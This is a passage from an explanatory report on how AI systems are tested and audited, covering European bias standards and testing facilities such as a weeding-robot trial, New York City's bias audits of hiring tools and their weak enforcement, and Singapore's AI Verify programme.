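Suppose *d* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs. Reliability is then equal only if *f* is zero, meaning that the tool never recommends an unqualified person. Selection rates are equal only if *d* equals *f*, meaning that the tool recommends unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. A perfect tool would therefore be equally reliable for both groups but would still select them at different rates.

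Another weakness of equal detection is that it depends on records of who is qualified. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 notes that "ground truth", the answers testers treat as correct, does not always match the real world. If past employers overlooked ten good candidates in group B, the group has 30 qualified people, not the 20 on record. A tool that finds 16 of those 20 and none of the other ten has found only 53% of the qualified people, although the test reports 80%. Equal selection rates do not depend on these records, which is a good argument for the ratio of selection rates, the measure used in New York City's bias audits. The argument against it is that, to equalize the rates, an employer may have to pass over qualified people in one group and interview unqualified people in the other.

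According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise all the metrics at once. It does not choose between them.

### Who should set the limits

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the tests and sector "profiles" set the thresholds. For example, a general standard would define how to test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A profile for clinical software would then set a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and require the stated confidence to be reliable for each demographic group. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different thresholds, so laboratories could keep their tools and skills. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for harm.

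The European drafts follow the first half of this plan. The draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* states that the draft specifies no acceptable levels. EN 18286 and prEN 18283 treat test limits and bias tolerances in much the same way. The second half is mostly missing. None of the major projects on Portail Qualité's list is a profile for hiring, credit or education. Health is further along, with an international proposal on how healthcare organisations should identify and treat bias. Until sectors write their profiles, providers set these levels and limits themselves.

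Napolitano objects that this lets companies decide what counts as fair, and that the people affected cannot see the decision. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and most of the systems concerned are sold without an outside assessment. Bias is then discovered only if someone investigates. The campaign group Global Witness found that women made up 93% of the people in France who saw a Facebook job advertisement for preschool teachers, but 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. The French equalities regulator and its Dutch counterpart both found the delivery of such advertisements discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms are designed to reach the people most interested. That objective is also a company's choice, and outsiders could contest it only after Global Witness had measured the result.

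It would not obviously be better for a standards committee, rather than a company, to decide how many qualified applicants an employer may overlook for the sake of equal selection. The engineers on the committee join through national standards bodies and debate their drafts in confidence, and they have no better mandate than a company to make that decision. *Standardised bias?*, an article on European standards bodies and the AI Act, treats legitimacy and fundamental rights as limits of standardisation, alongside feasibility.

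Bisconti and Galisai seem right that a single limit for all sectors would be arbitrary, and the bias draft does constrain providers, because a company that must name its metric and tolerance before the test cannot afterwards pick the definition of fairness that makes its product look best. But if the Commission cites the standard in its present form, a provider could justify a generous tolerance, meet it and claim the presumption of conformity. An authority that thought the tolerance too wide would then have to prove its case. Legislators or sector regulators could set outer limits for uses where a mistake can deprive someone of a job or a loan. In the meantime, the Commission could ask providers to publish the metric and the tolerance. Publishing those two lines of the bias profile would reveal few, if any, trade secrets, and employers could compare products before buying one.

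## Europe's testing and experimentation facilities

A provider that sets its own acceptance threshold still needs somewhere to run the test. Testing a CV-screening tool takes only a computer and a set of old applications, but testing a weeding robot takes a weedy field at the right time of year and people to count the weeds. The EU and its member states have committed over €220 million to four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, which serve farming, health care, manufacturing and cities.

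### What a field adds

A developer could test a weeding robot's camera software on a benchmark of labelled photographs. The error rate would show how well the software recognises weeds, but not whether the hoe hits them or what happens when dust covers the lens. The developer's documents would cover only what the developer thought to measure. A testbed combines real equipment, realistic conditions and a measured ground truth, and testers can change one condition at a time.

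Machines can perform much worse in the field than in theory. CRA-W (2024), an agricultural research centre in Belgium, reported trials of spot sprayers, which detect weeds and spray only where they find them. Machines with on-board sensors should in theory have sprayed 17% to 95% less area than blanket spraying, but they saved only 3% to 67% and detected 13% to 62% of the weeds, depending on the crop. Blanket spraying was 98% effective. A spot sprayer also uses less herbicide when it misses weeds, so a saving means little unless someone has counted the weeds independently of the machine.

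Controlled variation is also useful in testing medical AI. The company Bee Medic wanted to know whether its camera-based software could track a patient's breathing in a real clinic, where people move. According to TEF-Health's *Breathing tracking model evaluation*, a German university compared several models on people who were moving a lot and people who were still. This kind of comparison shows how much movement reduces accuracy, if the testers also have a reference measurement of breathing, such as from a chest belt.

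Field tests are expensive and require a complete robot, but *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, concludes that they provide insights that laboratories and simulations cannot. It also finds that researchers often run field tests ad hoc, which makes the results hard to compare.

### Four networks

Each of the four projects has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, according to the European Commission. They accept systems at technology readiness levels 6 to 8 out of 9, roughly from a prototype that works in realistic conditions to a finished product. *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, from the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network, lists locations in 16 member states.

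The farming network, agrifoodTEF, had 36 partners in nine countries and more than 100 test sites, according to Idele (2024), the French livestock institute. TEF-Health supports clinical validation and safety assessment, and AI-MATTERS tests software and industrial robots in realistic factory settings. CitCom.ai, the network for cities, has 32 partners in 11 countries. According to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *TEFs Networking the Networks* (2024), CitCom.ai's resources include 15 sites, 29 testing zones and five local digital twins (computer models of a city or district).

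A customer can buy a single test or a longer programme. LNE, which leads the French partners in three of the networks, offers simulations, virtual-reality tests, trials in real environments, cybersecurity tests and help writing an evaluation plan. It also certifies AI processes through the TEF programme. The first service TEF-Health delivered to a small company was LNE's assessment of the company's development process (TEF-Health, 2026). Other TEF-Health customers have brought software that reads heart traces, an exoskeleton for the arm and a program that automates hospital paperwork.

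Start-ups and small or medium-sized companies in the EU get a discount if they have a suitable prototype. agrifoodTEF advertises its help as free or discounted.

There appears to be no public count of users for all four networks. The European Commission reports that agrifoodTEF has a catalogue of more than 200 services and that partners are already delivering over 50 of them, but these figures don't show how many companies have used the services. agrifoodTEF's *Success Stories* lists 19 cases.

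### A weeding robot on trial

The Farming GT is an electric robot that hoes weeds between and within crop rows. Organic farmers want machines like this because they don't use chemical weedkillers and struggle to hire people to weed by hand. According to agrifoodTEF's *FarmingGT*, the robot covers up to ten hectares a day and works with more than 60 crops. It steers with cameras and other sensors instead of satellite positioning. A buyer would want to know whether it removes the weeds, spares the crop and leaves the soil in good condition.

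Josephinum Research, agrifoodTEF's Austrian partner, ran trials of the robot on working farms and offers the same kind of test to any developer. In agrifoodTEF's *Testing of weeding performance*, the customer can choose the crop, the locations and the number of repetitions. The season runs from April to June, or exceptionally to August, and bad weather can delay the work. The testers record the number of weeds and crop plants before and after weeding, the area each covers, the weather and details of the field.

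In an invented example of how to turn those counts into a result, the robot treats one strip of a field and a neighbouring strip gets no treatment.

| | Robot's strip | Untreated strip |
|---|---|---|
| Weeds before | 200 | 200 |
| Weeds a week later | 50 | 160 |
| Crop plants before | 100 | 100 |
| Crop plants a week later | 93 | 98 |

Weeds fell by 75% in the robot's strip, but dry weather also killed a fifth of the weeds in the untreated strip. Compared with the untreated strip, the robot removed about 69% of the weeds (1 − 0.25/0.80). It also destroyed about 5% of the crop. Waiting a week before counting is useful because uprooted weeds can take root again, but the untreated strip is then essential because weather can also kill weeds during that week.

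Measuring crop damage as well as weed removal can turn a good result for a weeding machine into a bad one. In experiments on sugar beet in 2022 and 2023, an AI-controlled weeder removed nearly 90% of the weeds within the rows but damaged a quarter of the crop on average. Most farmers would prefer a machine that removed fewer weeds but damaged less of the crop.

The number of repetitions matters as much here as the number of letters did in testing the letter-sorting software. Suppose a robot must remove at least 75% of the weeds, and on four plots it removes 72%, 76%, 84% and 88%. The average is 80%, but the lower 95% confidence limit is only about 71%, so the test does not show that the robot meets the target. With the same average and spread on twelve plots, the limit would be about 76% and the robot would pass. Counting more weeds on the same four plots would not help much, because weeds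 on one plot share the same soil, weather and machine settings.

Interreg Central Europe's *Successful tests for an AI-driven robot for organic agriculture* (2025) reports no significant increase in soil compaction after repeated passes by the real robot, which is the most specific published result for the machine. It also reports lower operating costs and faster weeding, but gives no figures. The trials also led to changes in the robot's settings, which Josephinum Research's agronomists helped to adjust for different soils and stages of crop growth.

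The weeding test measures the share of weeds removed and crop plants lost, but neither of the two published accounts includes these figures. The customer receives them in a report. In separate sugar beet experiments in 2024, the Farming GT and another robot removed up to 80% of the weeds within the rows. That figure is the best case, and a farmer deciding whether to buy would learn more from the average and the worst plot.

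Another problem is that settings adjusted during the trials may suit the trial farms but not the next one, just as software tuned on its own test data looks better than it is. The remedy would be for testers to hold back some fields, like sequestered data, and run the robot there once, after the developer has fixed the settings.

agrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries* describes how the Belgian research institute ILVO tested a spraying robot made by Exobotic Technologies. Plant nurseries have to spray the borders of their beds three or four times a season, and at a nursery with 13 kilometres of borders, each round took two workers a week. ILVO checked the robot's battery, drive and spray pattern, partly in an accredited laboratory, and Exobotic delivered the first machine to a Swedish customer at the end of 2025.

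The expected saving of "up to eight weeks" of work a season equals all the manual labour for four treatments, so it doesn't allow for the time spent filling the tank, supervising the robot or freeing it when it gets stuck. It was also a forecast, made before the machine's first full season, which was to run from March to October 2026. The hours the Swedish nursery recorded would be better evidence.

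### Would two facilities get the same result?

Test results from these facilities probably can't be used to compare products, at least for farm machines. Josephinum Research counts weeds on farms that the customer helps to choose. Another agrifoodTEF service uses dedicated experimental fields and adjusts the distance between rows to suit the robot. agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of Automatic Machines and Agricultural Robots* calls this service "fully customised for each device tested". This helps a developer find out whether its robot can work at all, but a farmer cannot use the results to compare two robots that were each tested at the row spacing that suited them.

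The methods for spot sprayers differ too. agrifoodTEF's *Spot-on for the Future* describes an Austrian test in which testers record where the liquid landed and compare that with the targets. *Evaluation of Precision Herbicide Application Systems*, also from agrifoodTEF, describes a method that can take six to eight months. It can include water-sensitive paper and a comparison with blanket spraying on a real farm, covering weed control, herbicide use and crop yield. A sprayer that hits its targets precisely could do well in the Austrian test but badly in the second if surviving weeds reduced the harvest.

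Even identical methods could give different savings in different fields. A perfect spot sprayer saves about 95% of the herbicide if weeds cover 5% of a field, but only about 40% if they cover 60%. The Austrian company Farm-ING's sprayer achieved a reduction of "up to 90%", a figure that depends on the field as well as the machine. agrifoodTEF's *Optronia* credits another sprayer with "more than 90%" in one passage and "up to 90%" in others. A buyer cannot tell what the test found, because one figure is a minimum and the other a maximum.

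The programme's aims include common European test methods, according to LNE. Two facilities could check progress by testing the same robot on similar fields, with the same crop, row spacing and number of plots, and publishing the difference in their results. Testing laboratories in longer-established disciplines routinely make such comparisons. Standardisation is also a problem outside farming. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) complain that AI tests are growing in number but lack standardisation, and that combining results from different tools is laborious.

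### Sandboxes and help for the authorities

People often confuse the testing facilities with two other arrangements connected to the AI Act. In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises a trial and advises the provider on the law. Union testing support is for the authorities, who may need a laboratory when they suspect that a product already on sale breaks the rules.

| | Testing facility | Regulatory sandbox | Union testing support |
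|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Research institutes, companies and other partners | A public authority | Testing bodies working for authorities |
| Who asks for help | The developer | The developer | A market surveillance authority or the Commission |
| When | Mostly before sale | Before sale | After sale |
| What it produces | A test report | Guidance and an exit report | Evidence or advice for enforcement |

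The United Kingdom's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, for companies with new financial products. The AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Participation is voluntary, and the basic service is free for start-ups and small companies. Buscemi and colleagues describe two versions of the sandbox. In the core version, the authority advises on risk classification and procedures, and the extended version adds technical tests. The authority can run the core version alone but needs technical experts for the extended one. The four testing facilities could supply some of these experts.

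A provider remains liable for harm caused in a sandbox, for example if a supervised hospital trial of its triage program harms a patient. Buscemi and colleagues read the Act as allowing some temporary exemptions, such as from documentation duties, as long as fundamental rights are not at risk.

Providers can also test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, subject to safeguards. The Act originally allowed this only for the listed uses, such as hiring and education. The 2026 amendment extended it to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, although other laws on such trials still apply. The amendment also simplified the paperwork by letting sandbox projects include their plans for real-world testing in the sandbox plan. The AI Office may set up its own sandbox for the systems it supervises.

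Testing for the authorities is much less developed. In 2024 the Commission invited proposals for a pilot with a budget of €1.5 million, less than 1% of the budget for the four facilities. The pilot's tasks, listed in Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, included developing test procedures, trying them on AI systems and training market surveillance staff. Ideal-ist's record shows no funded project and only an estimated date for signing a grant, so it doesn't establish that the pilot began.

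This imbalance is worrying because most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act can be sold without an outside assessment. An authority that suspects a CV-screening tool of rejecting too many qualified women needs applicants' records, a testing method and people who can defend the result in court. The tool's developer can get subsidised help to prepare its side of the case.

### Estonia's testbed

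*Estonia Launches AI Testbed to Support Safe, Trustworthy Development* (Werner, 2026) describes a national service in Estonia that combines technical tests and legal advice. It is free for government agencies and small and medium-sized companies. The service includes testing tools, secure data environments and powerful computers, as well as help with risk assessments and reviews of data protection and fundamental rights.

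For example, an Estonian town that wants software to rank applications for housing support would send the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs a short description of the software and the help the town needs. In a first consultation, staff assess the software's risk level and decide which requirements apply. If they accept the project, they draw up a testing plan. The town might first run the software on old applications in the secure environment, then on a limited number of new ones under supervision. At the end, the town may receive a written report on the software's compliance.

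The combination makes sense for a small country, where the same few specialists would otherwise advise several bodies separately. It also lets lawyers and testers agree early on what to measure. For the housing software, they could decide whether wrongly ranking an urgent family low is worse than wrongly ranking another family high, and set a separate limit for each error. Real-world trials were due to begin only in the second half of 2026, so it is too early to judge the service by its results.

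### Test reports as evidence of conformity

A report from a testbed can support a claim of conformity but cannot establish it alone. A provider that assesses its own system can include the report in its technical documentation, and a notified body can also consider it. The exit report from a sandbox has a similar status. Buscemi and colleagues say it may serve as supporting evidence in later audits, and they describe the authority's advice as an interpretation of the law rather than a formal assessment.

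LNE tells customers that the facilities' services "can also lead to CE marking". Good test results do help a company through the procedure, but a testbed report brings no presumption of conformity. For that, a provider generally has to follow harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. The facility also measures only what the customer orders, so if the customer has set no acceptance threshold, the test produces a measurement but no pass or fail result.

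Independence is a harder problem. agrifoodTEF presents its results as independent evidence for buyers, and Optronia's case mentions the commercial value of third-party verification. But ILVO gave Exobotic engineering support on the vehicle and the sprayer and also tested them. Josephinum Research both adjusted the Farming GT's settings and monitored its performance. Staff who have spent months improving a machine will find it hard to report that it still doesn't work.

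Such help is a good use of public money, since a developer with an unfinished robot needs advice more than a test result. The facilities could keep offering it and still produce stronger evidence if another partner in the network ran the final test. That partner would receive the finished machine, a fixed protocol and a threshold set in advance. With 36 partners, agrifoodTEF could probably arrange this for most products.

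### Audits, and the end of the grants

There appears to be no independent public evaluation of the four facilities alone. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) covered them in a wider review and found that EU-funded AI infrastructure, including testing facilities, had been slow to get going, according to EU Reporter's summary. The European Commission (2024) replied that the facilities were fully operational as of March 2024. Both statements can be true, because agrifoodTEF had started more than a year earlier.

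*Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026), carried out for the Commission, assesses the EU programme that funds the facilities. It counts them among the programme's major achievements up to the end of 2024. It also recommends greater use of the infrastructure the programme has built, incentives for small companies and public bodies to use it, and a plan for its long-term survival. More than 55,100 businesses had engaged with the programme, but that figure covers all its activities, including supercomputers and advice centres. *Early Perspectives on the Digital Europe Programme* (2025), an academic study, also examines the programme as a whole, through the projects it has funded.

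An evaluation of the facilities would need different measures, such as how often tested products later failed in use, how often a test led a developer to change or abandon a product, and how closely results from two sites agree. Success stories cannot provide these measures because they are unlikely to include failures, such as a robot destroying a crop.

Little time remains for such a study. Fondazione Edmund Mach's *AgriFoodTEF Test and Experimentation Facilities for the Agri Food Domain* gives 31 January 2028 as the project's end date, two months after the AI Act's requirements begin for the listed high-risk uses and six months before they begin for AI in regulated products. If TEF-Health, which started in the same year, ends at about the same time, small makers of medical AI will lose their discount just before they have to comply.

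The four networks planned to discuss their long-term sustainability in Brussels on 18 November 2026, according to CoordinaTEF's *Europe’s AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month* (2026). Charging developers the full price would be simplest, but it would tempt small companies to buy four plots instead of twelve. Simmonds and colleagues suggest vouchers that companies could spend across borders, which would let a Spanish start-up pay for a test in Austria. Market surveillance authorities, which need laboratories, could also become customers. Their fees would give the facilities an income that does not depend on pleasing the companies whose products they test.

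## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City prescribes what bias audits must measure in software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

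Large employers use such software because they receive so many applications. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one financial year, about 29 for each post. It gave these figures in a comment on the draft rules to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. The comment appears in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

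### What the law requires

The law applies to software that produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's narrow interpretation of that phrase, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law covers only people who have applied for a specific job and employees up for promotion, so software that searches a database of CVs and invites people to apply needs no audit.

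The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit is therefore a third-party assessment, but the auditor needs no accreditation. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers to common questions, confirms that the department does not approve auditors. Before the rule was final, one member of the public had objected to this, arguing that auditors sell a service, may favour large clients and should follow rules of their own, as financial auditors do.

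An employer must tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

For software that decides who advances, the auditor calculates two quantities:

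selection rate = people in the group who advance / people in the group who applied

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the software gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and each of the 14 combinations of the two.

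US federal guidelines on employment discrimination include a rule of thumb for such ratios, called the four-fifths rule. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure harms a group, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination.

Local Law 144 does not require a tool to reach a ratio of 0.8, or any other ratio. DCWP's rule gives the example of an imaginary employer whose software scores applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men score above the median, compared with three of the 12 Asian women, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33 (25% divided by 75%). An employer that published this result could keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144. It might well be breaking anti-discrimination laws, but the city's Commission on Human Rights handles those complaints, not DCWP.

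The four-fifths rule also works badly for very small and very large groups. In another of the department's examples, software advances seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The department's rule lets the auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do, provided the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, but it means the smallest groups may never get a meaningful test.

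With large groups, a ratio above 0.8 can still reflect a real difference in selection rates. Suppose software advances 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the ratio for women is 0.84. If men and women had the same underlying chance of advancing, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. The ratio is also a poor measure of differences in rejection rates. Software that advances 96% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.83, but it rejects women five times as often as men.

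Employers cannot swap the ratio for a more flattering measure, whereas the draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, lets providers choose their own metric. New York's results are also public, so outsiders can check the arithmetic and compare products.

### A hundred applicants of unknown sex

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports how many there were. In the example with 500 men and 500 women, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. The next table shows how much they could change the result.

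| The 100 applicants | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 250 of 500 (50%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.84 |
| All women, all rejected | 250 of 500 (50%) | 210 of 600 (35%) | 0.70 |
| All women, 46 advance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 256 of 600 (43%) | 0.85 |
| 46 men who advance, 54 women who are rejected | 296 of 546 (54%) | 210 of 554 (38%) | 0.70 |

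Counting just 26 rejected women from the 100, and leaving out the rest, would bring the ratio below 0.8. An auditor who knew that the software had advanced 46 of the 100 could rule out the second row of the table. The fourth row would still be possible, however unlikely, so knowing the selection rate of the missing applicants would not be enough to determine the ratio.

The department's example has the same weakness. It reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, with 170 of 390 advancing, and notes that the calculation excludes 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 22 of those 250 were Black applicants whom the software rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

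Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, investigated how often this happens. The researchers, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. In a few, most applicants had missing data.

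The researchers then assumed, for each group in turn, that all the missing applicants belonged to it and that the software had rejected them. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they instead distributed the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. The second figure is more useful, but it still assumes that the software rejected all the missing applicants, so it doesn't show how many ratios are actually below 0.8.

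DCWP does not allow employers or auditors to fill gaps in the data with software that infers an applicant's sex or race, such as FairFace, which Autischer and colleagues used in their emotion-recognition study. The ban avoids the errors such software makes, but an employer that wants complete data must persuade applicants to provide it. A better compromise would be to require a range for each ratio, calculated from the number of applicants whose data are missing, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

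### Whose applicants?

An auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. If there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any other data. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant" and sets no requirements for test data, except that the summary must explain where they came from.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the rest were unclear. Some of the test data could not have revealed any bias. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores do not depend on race or sex, so with enough applicants every ratio will be close to 1, whatever the real software does. In another audit, the test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

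A different problem with historical data is that an auditor may pool records from several employers, even if they are not hiring for similar jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Suppose a bank and a retailer use the same software, and each has 500 male and 500 female applicants. The bank advances 250 men and 150 women, for a ratio of 0.60. The retailer advances 250 of each. The bank's applicants would see the pooled ratio of 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

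Readers usually cannot tell how much of a published audit concerns the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in different employers' reports, and they think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue. Pooling data from several employers is lawful and may explain the duplication, but the reports did not make clear whether this had happened.

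Another weakness is the use of the median to audit software that scores applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which means the two groups' rates are equal. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. Employers set their own cut-offs, but the rule does not require auditors to use them. Holistic AI, which carries out these audits, had warned the department in January 2023 that some distributions of scores could make the metric misleading.

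Auditors did not all calculate impact ratios the same way, even though the formula was prescribed. The formula divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had used a different group's rate as the denominator.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of compliance, reported its findings five months after enforcement started. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

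The researchers explain that these figures don't prove widespread lawbreaking. An employer with no published audit may not use this kind of software at all. It may use the software but believe that the law doesn't cover it, or it may not have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have completed an audit and decided that publishing was too risky. It may also have posted the report where nobody can find it, and employers can lawfully send notices by email, where outsiders won't see them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law.

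The main cause is that employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. A company that gives a CV-screening tool's score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 40% needs an audit, but a company that uses the same tool and weights the two equally does not, because the score does not outweigh the other factor. The score could still decide every close case at the second company. Rejected applicants cannot see these weights, and no one has to report them to the city.

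The EU's AI Act also lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk, but the provider must document its reasons and register the system. A New York employer that decides it is exempt has no comparable duty. If each such employer published a short statement naming the software and the reason for the exemption, the city could check much of the null compliance.

Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software treats applicants fairly, because employers can withhold bad results and have a reason to do so. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine for breaking the law all year would be at most $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

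Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits, which is compatible with the previous finding. If each ratio had a 96% chance of being above 0.8 and the ratios were independent, an audit with all 23 ratios would have a 61% chance of containing at least one below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

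The later study also found few published audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the tool, but only 13 of the 25 reports found for 2023 had a counterpart for 2024. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its system "ineffective". The Comptroller published the findings in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

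According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. DCI also carried out all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicated results.

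The difference between one and 17 is striking because this was the easiest part of the job. All 32 companies had published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had already found, so checking them required no search for hidden software. But the Comptroller's findings are potential violations, and the department declined to investigate them all fully, so nobody has established how many were actual violations.

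DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. One operator told a caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even if 311 had worked properly, most violations would have gone unreported, because applicants rarely know what software an employer uses or how much it affects hiring decisions.

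In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work. She described an "education-first approach" and said that there had not been many complaints (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's Office of Technology and Innovation did have technical experts, but the Comptroller found that the department had made little use of them in its investigations.

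In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, proper records, technical help with reviewing audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. These refusals weaken its defence, because a department that relies on complaints and doesn't study why it gets so few is unlikely to see evidence of widespread non-compliance.

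### What enforcement can change

The city has since put more effort into enforcement. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Automated decision-making is one of its early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy, which emphasises enforcing existing laws.

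There appears to be no public report of a penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026. For the earlier period, Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that enforcement actions were rare and that no one followed up to make sure employers had corrected the problems.

Better staff could fix the weak checking fairly quickly by comparing each year's reports with the previous year's, asking for missing ones, and rejecting audits that rest on random numbers. They could also ask large employers what software they use, because the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. These steps would not bring exempt employers under the law or make impact ratios more informative.

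However, the department could fix much of the rest without a new law. The narrow definition of "substantially assist" comes from the department's own rule, not from the City Council's text. In the same rule, the department chose the median and allowed pooled data and test data. It could extend the definition to any score that affects who advances, and require separate results for each employer at the cut-off that employer uses. Employers could fairly object to the cost, and small ones would often have too few applicants for a useful result. They could reasonably keep the option of pooled data if the report also showed their own numbers.

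If the audits had a pass mark of 0.8, a lower impact ratio would be better treated as a reason to investigate a tool than as a reason to ban it. The impact ratio does not take qualifications into account, as other common measures of fairness do, so a low ratio may reflect differences between applicants rather than a fault in the software. A comment on the draft rule also objected that recruiters who skim a CV for ten seconds are biased too, and nobody audits them. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 could be an improvement on the screening it replaced.

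Even requiring employers to investigate a low ratio would be premature under the present rules on data. An employer whose real applicants produced a ratio of 0.6 would have to investigate, while one whose auditor used random scores would not. The department would first have to make sure that every audit is based on the software in use and the people who actually applied.

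## Singapore's pilots and its accreditation of AI testers

Singapore has begun accrediting AI testers while its testing programme is still voluntary, whereas New York made bias audits compulsory before anyone had settled who was competent to carry them out. Singapore published a framework for self-assessment in 2022, paired companies with testing firms in 2025, and issued guidance based on what they learned in January 2026. It announced its first five accredited testing firms in October 2026.

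The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, leads this work with its not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation has more than 200 members, including Google, Microsoft and the testing firm Resaro.

### AI Verify

AI Verify consists of a checklist and a software toolkit. The checklist covers an organisation's practices under 11 principles, such as transparency, accountability and fairness. One item recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

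The toolkit tests three of the principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. It is for traditional AI, which typically produces a number or a category. For a model that approves loans, a fairness test compares results between groups, and a robustness test checks whether small changes to an application alter the decision. An explainability test estimates which details influenced the decision most. For the other eight principles, the organisation provides its own documents as evidence. Because an organisation applies AI Verify to its own system, the result is a first-party assessment and not a certificate.

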